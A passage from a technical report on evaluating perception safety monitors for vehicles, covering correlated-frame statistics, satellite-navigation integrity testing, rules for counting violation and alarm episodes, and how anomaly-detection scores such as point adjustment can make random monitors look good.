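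Navigation engineers also divide the false-alert budget by the number of samples. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (Joerger, Racelis and colleagues, 2021) uses 360 samples for an hour with a 10-second time to alert. A tentative requirement of one loss of continuity in 100,000 hours would allow each sample a continuity-loss probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. The receiver must subtract an allowance for faults it does not monitor, then divide the rest among its separate tests. *Implementation of the Reference Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (She, Misovec and colleagues, 2023), which compares six independently written versions of the algorithm, specifies 450 samples an hour for both undetected errors and false alerts.

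The checkpoint argument is weaker for false alerts, because a two-second alert can begin and end between checkpoints 10 seconds apart and may still interrupt the operation. Blanch and colleagues allow the number of samples for continuity to differ from the number for integrity.

An older standard used far fewer samples because it treated position errors as perfectly correlated within 360 seconds and independent beyond that, as Mimouni, Maliet and Antic (2023) explain in *A simple and robust K-factor computation method for GNSS integrity needs*. An hour then contains ten samples and a 150-second approach contains one. They point out that one sample is the most optimistic choice possible for the approach, since it is correct only if the error stays constant relative to its expected size.

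Their alternative is to assume that all the samples are independent. For errors that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, they prove that independence gives the highest possible chance that at least one error exceeds a given number of standard deviations. Any correlation can only lower it. For a total risk of one in ten million, the required protection level is:

| Independent samples | Protection level, in standard deviations |
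|---|---|
| 1 | 5.33 |
| 25 | 5.88 |
| 150 | 6.17 |
| 3,600 | 6.66 |

Allowing for 3,600 samples instead of one increases the protection level by only 25%, because very large Gaussian errors are rare. Extreme scores from a perception monitor may be more common than a Gaussian distribution implies. If so, the alarm threshold must rise much further to achieve the same reduction in false alarms, and the monitor will miss more errors.

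Estimates of the effective number of samples vary with the noise model and the definition. *ARAIM Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI* simulated time-correlated errors and estimated more than 1,700 effective samples in a case study. Using that number reduced the availability of vertical guidance by about 6%. *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM* compared the simulated risk over an hour with the risk at a single moment and found that the resulting correction reduced worldwide availability by at most about 1%.

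*Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) describes a draft test procedure for the next standard in which each trial simulates one hour with an injected fault. The receiver fails the trial if its position error exceeds the protection level without detection at any time during the hour. The trial counts as one failure whether this happens in one sample or a thousand.

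The permitted risk is one in ten million per hour, which would take more than 300 million trials to test directly. The draft raises the fault rate in the simulation and scales the permitted risk to match, which brings it to 8.3 failures per 100,000 trials. The test then needs about 380,000 trials. With a failure threshold of 45, an acceptable receiver has a 99% chance of passing, and one with twice the permitted risk has a 99% chance of failing.

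The simulated noise has a correlation time of four seconds. This is short enough to create many separate opportunities for failure in an hour, but too long for a receiver to average out the noise before an alert is due.

Perception developers can copy the hourly trials more easily than the scaling, which relies on published rates and durations for satellite faults. No comparable figures exist for perception errors, so developers who simulate these errors at higher than real rates must first assume how often each kind occurs.

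### How much evidence correlated frames contain

Correlation also makes a measured rate less certain than the number of frames suggests. The usual correction for an average over a long sequence is:

- effective sample size = *n* × (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 + *r*)

Here *n* is the number of frames and *r* is the lag-one correlation, the correlation between the values in consecutive frames. The formula assumes that the correlation is *r* for neighbouring frames, *r*² for frames two apart, and so on. This holds in the two-state model, where *r* is the persistence probability minus the probability that a run begins after a frame that is not part of one.

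In the running example, a run of misses begins with probability 0.0125 after a frame that the monitor catches. The correlation is therefore 0.95 − 0.0125 = 0.9375, and (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 + *r*) is 1/31. About 31 consecutive frames, or 3.1 seconds, give as much information about the miss rate as one independent frame.

Keeping only some of the frames doesn't solve the problem unless the gaps are long. Samples taken every 0.3 seconds, the spacing that Antonante and colleagues used, would still have a correlation of 0.82 in this example. About ten of them would equal one independent sample, which is again about three seconds of data.

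Violation episodes are short and separate, so the long-sequence formula needs adjusting. Each new episode brings some fresh information even if its own frames are almost identical. In the running example, one 20-frame episode is worth about 1.5 independent frames. An evaluation with 100 independent episodes has 2,000 frames and finds a miss rate of 20%. These are the approximate 95% margins of error:

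| How the evaluator treats the 2,000 frames | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | 2,000 | ±1.8 percentage points |
| 100 independent episodes | 147 | ±6.5 percentage points |
| One unbroken sequence | 65 | ±9.8 percentage points |

Treating the frames as independent makes the margin of error more than three times too narrow. A difference of four percentage points between two monitors could look convincing but be due to chance.

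Effective sample size is meant for averages, and using it to calculate the chance of a missed episode gives nonsense. With a per-frame miss rate of 20%, the long-sequence formula counts 20 frames as 0.65 of a frame, so the calculated chance of missing all of them is 0.2 to the power 0.65, or 35%. The true chance can't exceed 20%, the chance of missing a single frame.

The effective sample size for estimating a rate differs from the number of effective samples in satellite navigation, which is used to calculate the chance of at least one event. The 100 frames of the junction crossing give about as much information about the false-alarm rate as 5 independent frames would, but the chance of at least one false alarm during the crossing is about 11 times the chance in a single frame.

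### Error bars from whole episodes

Resampling whole episodes avoids the need for a correlation formula. From 100 recorded episodes, the evaluator draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the frames of each episode together. The evaluator calculates the miss rate from this set and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. The same draws also provide an interval for the share of missed episodes.

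False alarms can occur at any time, so the evaluator divides the recording into blocks and resamples those. The blocks should be much longer than the longest runs of false alarms, because splitting a run loses the correlation between its frames, which the method is meant to preserve. If episodes from the same drive share weather, a road or a faulty sensor, the evaluator should resample whole drives, because a hundred episodes from three such drives may provide little more evidence than three independent episodes.

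Resampling fails when the event never occurred in the data. If the monitor missed none of the 100 episodes, every resampled set will also contain no missed episodes, and the interval will have zero width. A standard calculation for independent trials gives an upper bound of about 3% on the missed-episode rate at 95% confidence. Counting the 2,000 frames instead of the 100 episodes does not lower this bound.

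### The extremal index

Many monitors raise an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. Extreme value theory covers such exceedances in general and measures their clustering with the extremal index, usually written θ. In the limit of a very high threshold, θ is one divided by the mean number of exceedances per cluster. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) credits Leadbetter with proving the link to mean cluster size in 1983, and Hsing with showing in 1987 that separate clusters become independent in that limit.

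These results imply that if each frame has an alarm with probability *p*, the chance of no alarm in *n* frames is about (1 − *p*) to the power *n*θ. In the running example, false alarms have a mean run length of 10 frames, so θ is about 0.1, and the 36,000 frames in an hour behave like 3,600 independent ones. The approximation gives a 2.7% chance of an hour without a false alarm, which matches the earlier table.

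The simplest way to estimate θ is to solve the counting identity for it. *Scan Statistics for Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes with Extreme-Value Calibration* (2026), which applies the theory to genetic data, divides the number of unbroken runs above a threshold by the number of exceedances. *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* (2026) also joins exceedances separated by short gaps, so its estimate depends on the maximum gap allowed.

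Another estimator uses only the times between exceedances and needs no definition of a cluster. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (2026) applies it to a controller that must keep a system within limits despite random disturbances. At a high threshold, the gaps between exceedances are very short within a cluster and long and random between clusters. The estimator divides every gap by the mean gap, and its estimate of θ is 2 divided by the average square of these scaled gaps. The estimate is near 1 for independent exceedances and falls as stronger clustering makes the gaps more uneven.

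A perception monitor can break the theory's conditions. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) discusses conditions that keep a sequence from staying above a high threshold for too long, but a dirty lens could hold a monitor's score above its threshold for the rest of a drive. *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) also notes that, for some sequences, θ is not one over the mean cluster size. The counting identity still holds in such cases, because it describes a particular recording and involves no limit.

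### Rice's formula and the choice of threshold

A mean run length measured at one threshold may be wrong at another. Rice's formula, which the engineer Stephen Rice published in 1944, shows why for a score that varies smoothly over time. It gives the average number of times per second that the score rises through a threshold, and each such crossing starts an alarm. The rate is the probability density of the score at the threshold multiplied by the score's average upward speed there, counting downward movement as zero. For a Gaussian score, this becomes:

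- alarms per second = (*v* ÷ 2π*s*) × exp(−*u*² ÷ 2*s*²)

Here *u* is the height of the threshold above the mean score, *s* is the standard deviation of the score, and *v* is the standard deviation of its rate of change. Dividing the share of time above the threshold by the alarm rate gives the mean length of an alarm, which is the counting identity in continuous time.

Suppose that *s* is 1 and *v* is 1 per second:

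| Share of time in alarm | Threshold, in standard deviations | Alarms per hour | Mean length of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 148 | 1.2 s |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 4.8 | 0.74 s |

Raising the threshold cuts the time in alarm by a factor of 50 but the number of alarms by a factor of only about 31, because the remaining alarms are shorter. A developer who measured run lengths at the lower threshold and reused them at the higher one would predict 3 alarms an hour instead of the correct 4.8.

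Frame-by-frame noise can make a score near the threshold cross it many times during what a passenger would experience as a single disturbance. Rice's formula doesn't apply to a score that jumps independently in every frame, because such a score has no well-defined rate of change, and the number of crossings grows with the frame rate. The monitor's alarm count then depends on how many alarm-free frames must pass before the next alarm counts as a new one.

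## Deciding what counts as one episode

Turning frame labels into episodes requires rules for where each violation and each alarm begins and ends, and for which alarms count as catching which violations. Different rules can give very different counts for the same recording.

### Where an episode begins and ends

Suppose an alarm is on in every other frame for two seconds, at ten frames per second. This counts as ten episodes if a single frame without an alarm ends an episode, but only one if the evaluator ignores one-frame gaps.

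The longest gap allowed between alarms in the same episode should depend on how the vehicle responds. If the fallback keeps the car braking for three seconds after the last alarm frame, alarms less than three seconds apart cause a single interruption and belong to one episode. For violations, the gap depends on how long the rest of the system takes to recover. In the simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, cars crashed after the missing vehicle had reappeared, so one correct frame in the middle of a violation should not end it.

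Filling longer gaps can merge separate events. *DANCE* (2026), which detects events in recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG), tried gap-filling on three older networks whose output tended to fragment. Gap-filling did not consistently improve their event scores, and filling longer gaps often lowered the scores for this reason.

A threshold can also split one violation into several. If a detection counts as wrong when it is more than 2 metres from the real object, an error that hovers around 2 metres will start and end a violation every few frames. Ending the violation only when the error falls below a lower threshold, such as 1.5 metres, prevents this.

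Some evaluators ignore violations below a minimum duration. This is reasonable if the vehicle can tolerate short errors, but frequent brief errors made Piazzoni and colleagues' pedestrian scenario dangerous. The count also depends on whether the evaluator bridges gaps between errors before or after applying the minimum. For example, if single correct frames separate three four-frame errors, bridging the gaps and then applying a ten-frame minimum leaves one 14-frame episode, whereas applying the minimum first removes all three errors.

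A minimum duration for alarms is fair only if the monitor in the vehicle also waits that long before raising an alarm. The detector in *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (2025) has this kind of delay, since it reports a seizure only when at least 8 of 10 consecutive segments look like one.

### One object or the whole scene

If a detector misses a pedestrian in frames 1 to 10 and a cyclist in frames 8 to 20, counting by object gives two violation episodes and counting by scene gives one. An alarm in frames 3 to 5 catches the scene-level episode but misses the cyclist's. Yatbaz and colleagues label whole scenes, which suits a monitor whose alarm stops the car, since a stopped car endangers neither person. Counting by object suits a monitor that flags individual objects for the planner to avoid.

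Counting by object requires a rule for pairing detections with real objects. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists the decisions involved. For example, a detector may report only the rear end of a long truck. The centre of the detected box can then be too far from the truck's centre to match, so the evaluator records both an undetected truck and a ghost object, even though the rear end is the part that matters to a car behind. The evaluator must also decide whether an object detected with the wrong class counts as one correct detection with a wrong label or as a miss plus a ghost object.

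Hoss applied the checklist to two existing evaluations. One was the nuScenes tracking benchmark, and the other compared a laser scanner beside a junction with video from a drone overhead.

| | nuScenes tracking | Drone comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance between centres | 2 m | 1.5 m, averaged over the track |
| What the evaluator matches | individual frames, keeping a match while it stays within the limit | whole tracks |
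| Tracks per real object | one at a time | several allowed |
| Missed frames | all count | not calculated |

Suppose a tracker loses a car for a second and then reports it as a new object. The nuScenes rules count the frames in that second as misses, but the drone rules can match both tracks to the same car and leave the gap unrecorded.

The checklist also covers processing time. If the evaluator timestamps each output with the sensor's measurement time, the results omit processing delays. A monitor alarm's timestamp should be the moment the vehicle can act on the alarm.

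### Episodes cut off by the recording

Short recordings cut off many episodes. If two-second violations start at random times, about 18% of those that appear in a 20-second scene will extend past its beginning or end. When a violation starts half a second before the recording ends and the monitor stays silent, nobody can tell whether the monitor would have raised an alarm later in the violation.

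*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which tests alarms for moments when a driver takes back control, leaves cut-off windows out of both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Applied to violations, this would remove long ones more often than short ones, because a recording is more likely to cut them off. An alternative is to include every violation that starts early enough for a useful alarm to come before the recording ends, whether or not the violation itself ends in time. A violation already under way in the first frame has no known onset, so it can't be used to measure delay. (Episodes that end because an alarm made the vehicle stop need separate treatment.)

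### Matching alarms to violations

The most lenient rule counts an episode as detected if an alarm overlaps it at all. Ziyabari, Shah and colleagues (2017) point out in *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events* that this rule gives full credit to a detector that catches one second of a ten-second seizure. NIST's *TRECVID ActEV 2021 Evaluation Plan*, for detecting activities in surveillance video, requires an overlap of at least one second, or half the activity if the activity lasts less than a second. For a vehicle, the time of the first alarm usually matters more than the overlap, as in the deer simulation.

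Evaluators often widen each violation's time window because its labelled start and end are imprecise. In nuScenes, where annotations are half a second apart, a tolerance of half a second is easy to justify. With wider tolerances, more false alarms count as correct by chance. In the running example, a two-second violation has about a 0.3% chance of overlapping a false alarm. Adding 30 seconds before it and 60 seconds after it raises this chance to about 9%. Tolerance after the violation is especially hard to justify for a vehicle, because an alarm that comes then is usually too late to help.

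*Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes* (2023) counts an alarm as false if it comes too long after the seizure's onset, either one or five minutes, depending on the limit used.

Another choice is whether one alarm can catch several violations. Ziyabari and colleagues give an example in which three seizures occur within ten seconds, and a single alarm runs from the middle of the first to the end of the last:

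| Rule | Correct | Missed | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 3 seizures | 0 | 0 |
| Each alarm counts for one seizure | 1 seizure | 2 | 0 |
| Second by second | 5 seconds | 1 | 3 |

The reverse case is several alarms during one violation. If six short alarms occur within one long seizure, the any-overlap rule records one detection and no false alarms, while the one-to-one rule also records one detection but counts the other five alarms as false. Calling them false is misleading if something was wrong, but in a vehicle, a passenger might still feel six separate jolts.

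An alarm may already be on when a violation begins. If it has triggered the fallback, the vehicle is protected, but the monitor may not have detected the new violation. A safety analysis can credit such an alarm, but a test of the monitor's ability to detect violations should require a new alarm or at least report these cases separately.

### One timeline under three rule sets

The timeline below shows six seconds at ten frames per second. Digits mark four violations and letters mark five alarms.

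```
frame       1       10        20        30        40        50        60
violation   .......11111111...22222222...........333333........444444...
alarm       ....aaaaaaaaaaaaaaaaa........b.c............dd......eeeeee..
```

The rule sets are:

- **Any overlap:** An alarm catches every violation it touches, and an alarm that touches none is false.
- **Merge and widen:** The evaluator first joins violations less than five frames apart, and does the same for alarms. Each violation then gains two frames before its start and three after its end, and any overlap counts.
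- **New alarm:** An alarm catches a violation only if it starts during that violation. All other alarms are false.

| | Any overlap | Merge and widen | New alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation episodes | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Missed episodes | 1 (violation 3) | 0 | 3 (violations 1, 2 and 3) |
| False alarms | 3 (*b*, *c*, *d*) | 1 (*b* and *c* joined) | 4 (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) |

The share of missed episodes ranges from zero to three quarters across the rule sets, although the frame-level miss and false-alarm rates stay at 43% and 34%. Alarm *d* begins after violation 3 has ended, so it counts as catching that violation only if the evaluator allows a tolerance. Alarm *a* counts as catching violations 1 and 2 under the first rule set but as a false alarm under the last.

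### SzCORE: scoring seizure detectors by event

The merge-and-widen rules are a miniature version of SzCORE, a standard for testing software that detects epileptic seizures in EEG recordings. Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024), in *SzCORE*, recommend reporting results both second by second and by event. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), which reimplements the event scoring, gives the order of the steps:

1. Merge seizures less than 90 seconds apart, and separately merge alarms less than 90 seconds apart.
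2. Split any seizure or alarm longer than five minutes into consecutive pieces of at most five minutes.
3. Extend each seizure by 30 seconds before its start and 60 seconds after its end.
4. Count a seizure as detected if any alarm overlaps its extended interval, however briefly.
5. Count an alarm as false if it overlaps no extended seizure.

One alarm can detect several seizures, and repeated alarms for the same seizure carry no penalty. Dan and colleagues allow tolerances because experts find it hard to mark exactly where a seizure starts and ends, and because an early alarm may help the patient. They split events at five minutes because seizures rarely last longer.

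The merging gap is 90 seconds, the sum of the two tolerances. A seizure extended by both tolerances is always longer than that and can't fit between two merged alarms, so merging never creates a detection that the tolerances would not have allowed. Merging can hide a false alarm, though. An alarm that ends 100 seconds before a seizure is false on its own, but if another begins 20 seconds before the seizure, the two merge into one correct alarm.

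The software for these rules, *Library for measuring performance of time series classification*, comes with an example recording of 66 minutes:

| Seizure (minutes) | Alarm (minutes) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8–12 | 8–12 | detected |
| 30–35 | 28–32 | detected |
| 48–50 | 50.5–51 | detected, because of the tolerance |
| none | 60–62 | false alarm |

When scored by event, the software detects all three seizures and raises one false alarm, a rate of 22 a day. Without tolerances, it would miss one seizure and raise two false alarms. When scored second by second, it detects only 55% of the seizure time.

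Dan and colleagues call their settings "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic" and expect some users to adapt them. Developers of perception monitors would have to adapt them, because a 90-second gap would merge dozens of two-second violations into one episode.

### HelpMeOut: credit only at the onset

*HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses much stricter rules. Its benchmark tests software for assistive robots that watch a person with cognitive impairment do a household task and must notice their mistakes, such as adding sugar with a fork. The software monitors simulated human actions rather than perception, but like a perception monitor, it has to raise an alarm at the right moment in a sequence.

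Only the step at which a mistake first becomes observable counts as positive. Later steps count as negative even if the consequences persist, so a late alarm earns no credit and counts as a false alarm. The first quarter of each task provides context and is not scored. If the person leaves out part of the task, the mistake becomes observable only when they declare the task finished, because until then they could still do that part.

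A separate score classifies the first alarm in each task as early, on target or late, or records that there was none. The false-alarm rate is the share of mistake-free tasks with any alarm. The table gives results for mistakes observable before the end of the task:

| Monitor | No alarm | Early | On target | Mistake-free tasks with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 89% | 5% | 100% |
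| Change detector | 6% | 77% | 7% | 81% |
| Best learned monitor | 52% | 4% | 38% | 12% |
| Human (smaller test) | 12% | 15% | 73% | 17% |

The random monitor would be the best of the four if the only criterion were whether an alarm occurred, but the timing categories show that its first alarm usually comes before anything has gone wrong.

On the six-second timeline, onset-only scoring would credit alarm *a* with the first frames of violations 1 and 2. Alarm *e* would get no credit because it starts one frame late. Of the 27 alarm frames, 25 would count as false, including most of those in which perception was wrong. The rule works for single-step mistakes, but it would penalise a perception monitor for keeping its alarm on while a violation lasts. Scoring only the frame in which each alarm starts would avoid this.

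### A monitor that never stops raising an alarm

Under the any-overlap rule, a useless monitor that raises an alarm in every frame has perfect episode counts if the data contain at least one violation. It misses no violations, and its single continuous alarm overlaps a violation, so it has no false-alarm episodes.

SzCORE prevents this by splitting long alarms, which turns a permanent alarm into 288 five-minute alarms a day, nearly all of them false. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, tested 28 algorithms on 4,360 hours of recordings from 65 patients. The winner detected 37% of seizures with 1.34 false alarms a day. Another detected 99%, but with 290 false alarms a day, about as many as a permanent alarm would produce. (Scattered alarms could give the same total.)

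The length of the pieces has to suit the application. With five-minute pieces, a car monitor that alarms constantly would have 12 false alarms an hour, only about three times the running example's 3.6. With two-second pieces, the length of a violation, it would have 1,800.

NIST uses two other safeguards. It counts each detection for only one activity, so a detection that spans the whole video catches just one. It also measures false alarms as a share of the time when the activity is absent, so a permanent alarm scores 100%.

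Time in alarm is worth reporting even for ordinary monitors. Two of the seizure detectors that Ziyabari and colleagues tested each raised 77 false alarms a day under the any-overlap rule, but one had 1,418 false slices a day and the other 6,738 when time was divided into short slices. *Weak self-supervised learning for seizure forecasting* counts all false alarms within an hour as one, so even a permanent alarm would count as at most 24 false alarms a day. The study also reports the share of time spent in warning, which would reveal a permanent alarm.

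The share of time spent in warning also gives a baseline for chance. *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* compares its predictor with one that issues warnings at random. A random predictor that spends 30% of the time in warning is expected to catch 30% of seizures. A permanent alarm catches every seizure, but it shows no skill because random warnings covering the same time would catch them all too.

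### Per hour, per kilometre, per violation or per trip

The running example's false-alarm rate looks different with each denominator:

| Denominator | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Hour of driving | 3.6 |
| Kilometre, at 50 km/h | 0.072 |
| 20-minute trip | 1.2 on average, with at least one in 70% of trips |
| Violation episode, at two violations an hour | 1.8 |

The rate per kilometre depends on speed, so a delivery robot moving at 5 km/h with the same hourly rate would have ten times as many false alarms per kilometre. The rate per violation improves when perception gets worse. With 20 violations an hour instead of two, it would fall from 1.8 to 0.18, although passengers would have just as many needless interruptions.

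An evaluation should report missed episodes both as a share of violations and as a number per hour. The share, 7.5% in the running example, is useful for comparing monitors on the same data. A safety argument needs the hourly number, which is 0.15 at two violations an hour and rises if perception fails more often.

A false alarm rate that looks low per trial can be high per hour. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022) describes a system that detects a robot's mistakes from the facial reactions of people nearby. The system averaged 0.61 false alarms per trial. The 23 participants produced about 25 minutes of video, or 65 seconds each, so this is roughly 34 false alarms an hour.

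*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* reports a false-alarm rate of 5.3% per short interval and 10.0% per window for the same alarms, and warns that neither is a rate per hour of driving. *BATON* (2026), which predicts when drivers will hand over or take back control, sets its thresholds by false alarms per hour, but it counts alarmed time bins rather than unbroken alarms. On one of its tasks, the better of two models caught 7.3% of transitions at one false alarm per hour and 11.5% at two.

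### Why correct silences have no natural count

At 10 frames per second, an hour without violations or alarms contains 36,000 true negatives, or frames in which the monitor is correctly silent, but no definite number of true-negative episodes. Hoss calls true negatives "not quantifiable" for object detection, because a list of objects doesn't include the places where nothing is present. When evaluating seizure detection, Dan and colleagues avoid specificity, the share of negatives that a detector correctly identifies. They consider non-seizure events ill-defined, and non-seizure seconds are so numerous that almost any detector scores very highly.

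An evaluator can create negatives by cutting time into windows, but the specificity then depends on their length. For the running example's false alarms:

| Window | Windows without a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 frame | 99.9% |
| 10 seconds | 98.9% |
| 1 minute | 94% |
| 20 minutes | 30% |

One measure that Ziyabari and colleagues tested comes from keyword search in speech. It treats every second as a trial, so the number of negatives is the total number of seconds minus the number of real events. The one-second length is purely a convention.

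Whole trips or recordings are easier to count. *EEGAgentBench* reports the share of seizure-free recordings in which the software raised at least one alarm. The same measure would work for trips without a violation if they are similar in length, since a longer trip allows more time for a false alarm.

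## Event-based scores and how they can mislead

Precision and recall can be computed without counting the time steps where a detector correctly raises no alarm, so they suit data in which anomalies are rare. They are the usual measures in time-series anomaly detection, the search for abnormal stretches in data such as server metrics and spacecraft telemetry. A detector gives each time step an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An unbroken run of abnormal steps is called an event. For a perception monitor, the time steps are frames and the events are violation episodes.

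Researchers usually combine precision and recall into an F1 score:

- precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms
- recall = 1 − miss rate
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is never more than twice the lower of the two, so perfect recall can't make up for terrible precision.

### Counting frames, events or both

Point-wise F1 is computed from frame counts, so covering more violation frames raises the score. *DQE* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares two outputs on a recording with several anomalies. The first covers a large part of one anomaly, misses the others, and scores 0.33. The second briefly catches every anomaly and scores 0.05. If one short alarm is enough to stop a vehicle, the second output is far safer despite its lower score.

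Event F1 applies the same formula to whole episodes:

- event recall = violations caught ÷ all violations
- event precision = violations caught ÷ (violations caught + false-alarm episodes)

The composite F-score combines event recall with point-wise precision. A single alarm frame is enough for a violation to count as fully detected, but every frame of false alarm lowers precision.

### Point adjustment

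Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment in 2018 for monitoring web applications. If a detector raises an alarm in any frame of an event, the evaluator marks the whole event as detected, then calculates point-wise F1. The reasoning is that one alert is enough to make an engineer investigate.

Suppose a monitor raises alarms at random in 2% of frames, and violations of 100 frames each fill 5% of the recording. The chance of at least one alarm during a violation is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. At ten frames per second, an hour looks like this:

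| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm frames | 36 | 1,561 |
| False-alarm frames | 684 | 684 |
| Precision | 5% | 70% |
| Recall | 2% | 87% |
| F1 | 0.03 | 0.77 |

The adjustment multiplies the number of correct alarm frames by 43 but doesn't change the number of false ones, so it inflates precision as well as recall. This monitor uses no information about perception and would interrupt a car about 670 times an hour. If violations lasted 20 frames, its adjusted score would be only 0.39.

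In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed, in theory and by experiment, that random anomaly scores could match the best published detectors under this protocol, which most studies in the field used. Their alternative, PA%K, adjusts an event only if the alarms cover at least K% of it. With K set to 20, a random monitor with alarms in 2% of frames will almost never cover enough of a 100-frame event, so its score falls back to 0.03.

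PA%K is a poor fit for many safety monitors, though. If a monitor raises an alarm for only the first half-second of a ten-second violation, the alarm covers 5% of the violation. The car may have started to brake by then, but PA%K with K set to 20 counts only the five alarm frames as detected.

The composite F-score, by contrast, gives the random monitor 0.09, because it combines the lenient event recall of 87% with the unadjusted precision of 5%. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, recommend it over point adjustment when one warning during an anomaly is enough.

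Point adjustment is still used. *Detecting the Undetectable*, a July 2026 paper on anomaly detection, reports point-adjusted scores while acknowledging that point adjustment can overestimate performance. It also reports point-wise F1 and the area under the PA%K curve as K varies from 0 to 100.

### Overlap and distance

Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, proposed a range-based score that gives partial credit for overlap. The recall for one violation is:

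- α × *e* + (1 − α) × *c* × *w*

Here *e* is 1 if any alarm overlaps the violation and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the weighted share of the violation that the alarms cover. The factor *c* penalises fragmentation. It is 1 if a single alarm overlaps the violation, and if several do, it can be 1 divided by their number. The weight α runs from 0 to 1. The evaluator averages this recall over all violations, so long ones count no more than short ones. Precision is the average share of each alarm that lies inside a violation, with an optional penalty when one alarm spans several violations.

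The choice of weights matters a great deal. Suppose α is 0 and a monitor raises one alarm during the first half-second of a two-second violation:

| Frames with the most weight | Recall for this violation |
|---|---|
| All equal | 0.25 |
| Early | 0.43 |
| Middle | 0.14 |
| Late | 0.07 |

Tatbul and colleagues suggest the middle weighting for hard braking in autonomous vehicles, because braking too early startles passengers and braking too late may cause a collision. This reasoning doesn't apply to a perception monitor. The violation begins when perception goes wrong, so an alarm in the violation's first frame can't be too early.

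Affiliation scores measure distance in time instead of overlap. The evaluator divides the recording at the midpoints between neighbouring violations, so each violation has its own zone. Within a zone, precision depends on how close the alarm frames are to the violation, and recall on how close the violation's frames are to an alarm. Each distance becomes a value between 0 and 1, and the score averages these values. An alarm just outside a violation therefore lowers the score only slightly. Like a wide tolerance window, this reduces the penalty for imprecise labels, but also for late alarms.

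Volume under the surface, or VUS, needs no alarm threshold. It starts from one of two curves that trace a monitor's performance over all thresholds. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, and the PR curve plots precision against recall. The evaluator widens each violation with a margin in which the label fades from 1 to 0, calculates the area under the curve, and repeats this for many margin widths:

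- VUS = the area under the curve, integrated over all margin widths up to a maximum

VUS has two versions, VUS-ROC and VUS-PR. Both measure how well the underlying score separates good frames from bad ones across thresholds, but a car runs its monitor at one threshold. Two monitors with the same VUS can perform very differently at that threshold.

### Penalties for delay

A simple way to penalise delay is to apply point adjustment only when an alarm comes within the event's first *k* frames. Otherwise, all the event's frames count as missed. With *k* set to 5, the random monitor's score drops from 0.77 to 0.13. Sørbø and Ruocco warn that precision can still be unreasonably high, because a timely alarm makes every frame of the event count as detected. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (Gim and Min, 2023) replaces the hard limit with credit that shrinks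 as the delay grows.

The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, or NAB, uses an S-shaped curve. With *x* as the alarm's position in the event's window, from −1 at the start to 0 at the end, the credit is:

- credit = 2 ÷ (1 + exp(5*x*)) − 1

Only the best-placed alarm in each window earns credit. Alarms after the window have a positive *x*, so they lose points, up to one point each. An alarm at the start of a window earns 0.99, and one halfway through earns 0.85. If a violation lasts two seconds and the car must react within half a second, an alarm halfway through comes at one second, which is too late, but it earns 86% as much as an alarm at the start. A hard limit fits this case better, provided that *k* is set from the vehicle's deadline.

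The table shows several of these scores for monitors 1 and 2 from the twenty-frame drawing at the start of this report, and for the random monitor. The range-based score uses equal weights, an α of 0 and no penalty for fragmentation.

| Score | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Random monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Event F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Composite F-score | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
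| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Point-adjusted F1, alarm within 5 frames | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Range-based F1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Only point adjustment places the random monitor near the others, though its column isn't strictly comparable because its recording has longer violations. Event F1 can't separate monitors 1 and 2, because the missed violation lowers monitor 1's score as much as three extra false alarms lower monitor 2's. The range-based ranking depends on how much credit a monitor gets when it raises more than one alarm during the same violation. If two alarms halve the credit, monitor 2 falls from 0.51 to 0.43, below monitor 1.

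### Random detectors and the best of many attempts

By 2026, PA%K, range-based scores, affiliation and VUS were the standard replacements for point adjustment. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, July 2026) tested whether detectors with no skill could score well on them. Its main data were the 250 series of the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with one anomaly. The anomaly typically lasts about 100 steps in a series of about 30,000. Five other benchmarks added 143 series, including server and spacecraft data.

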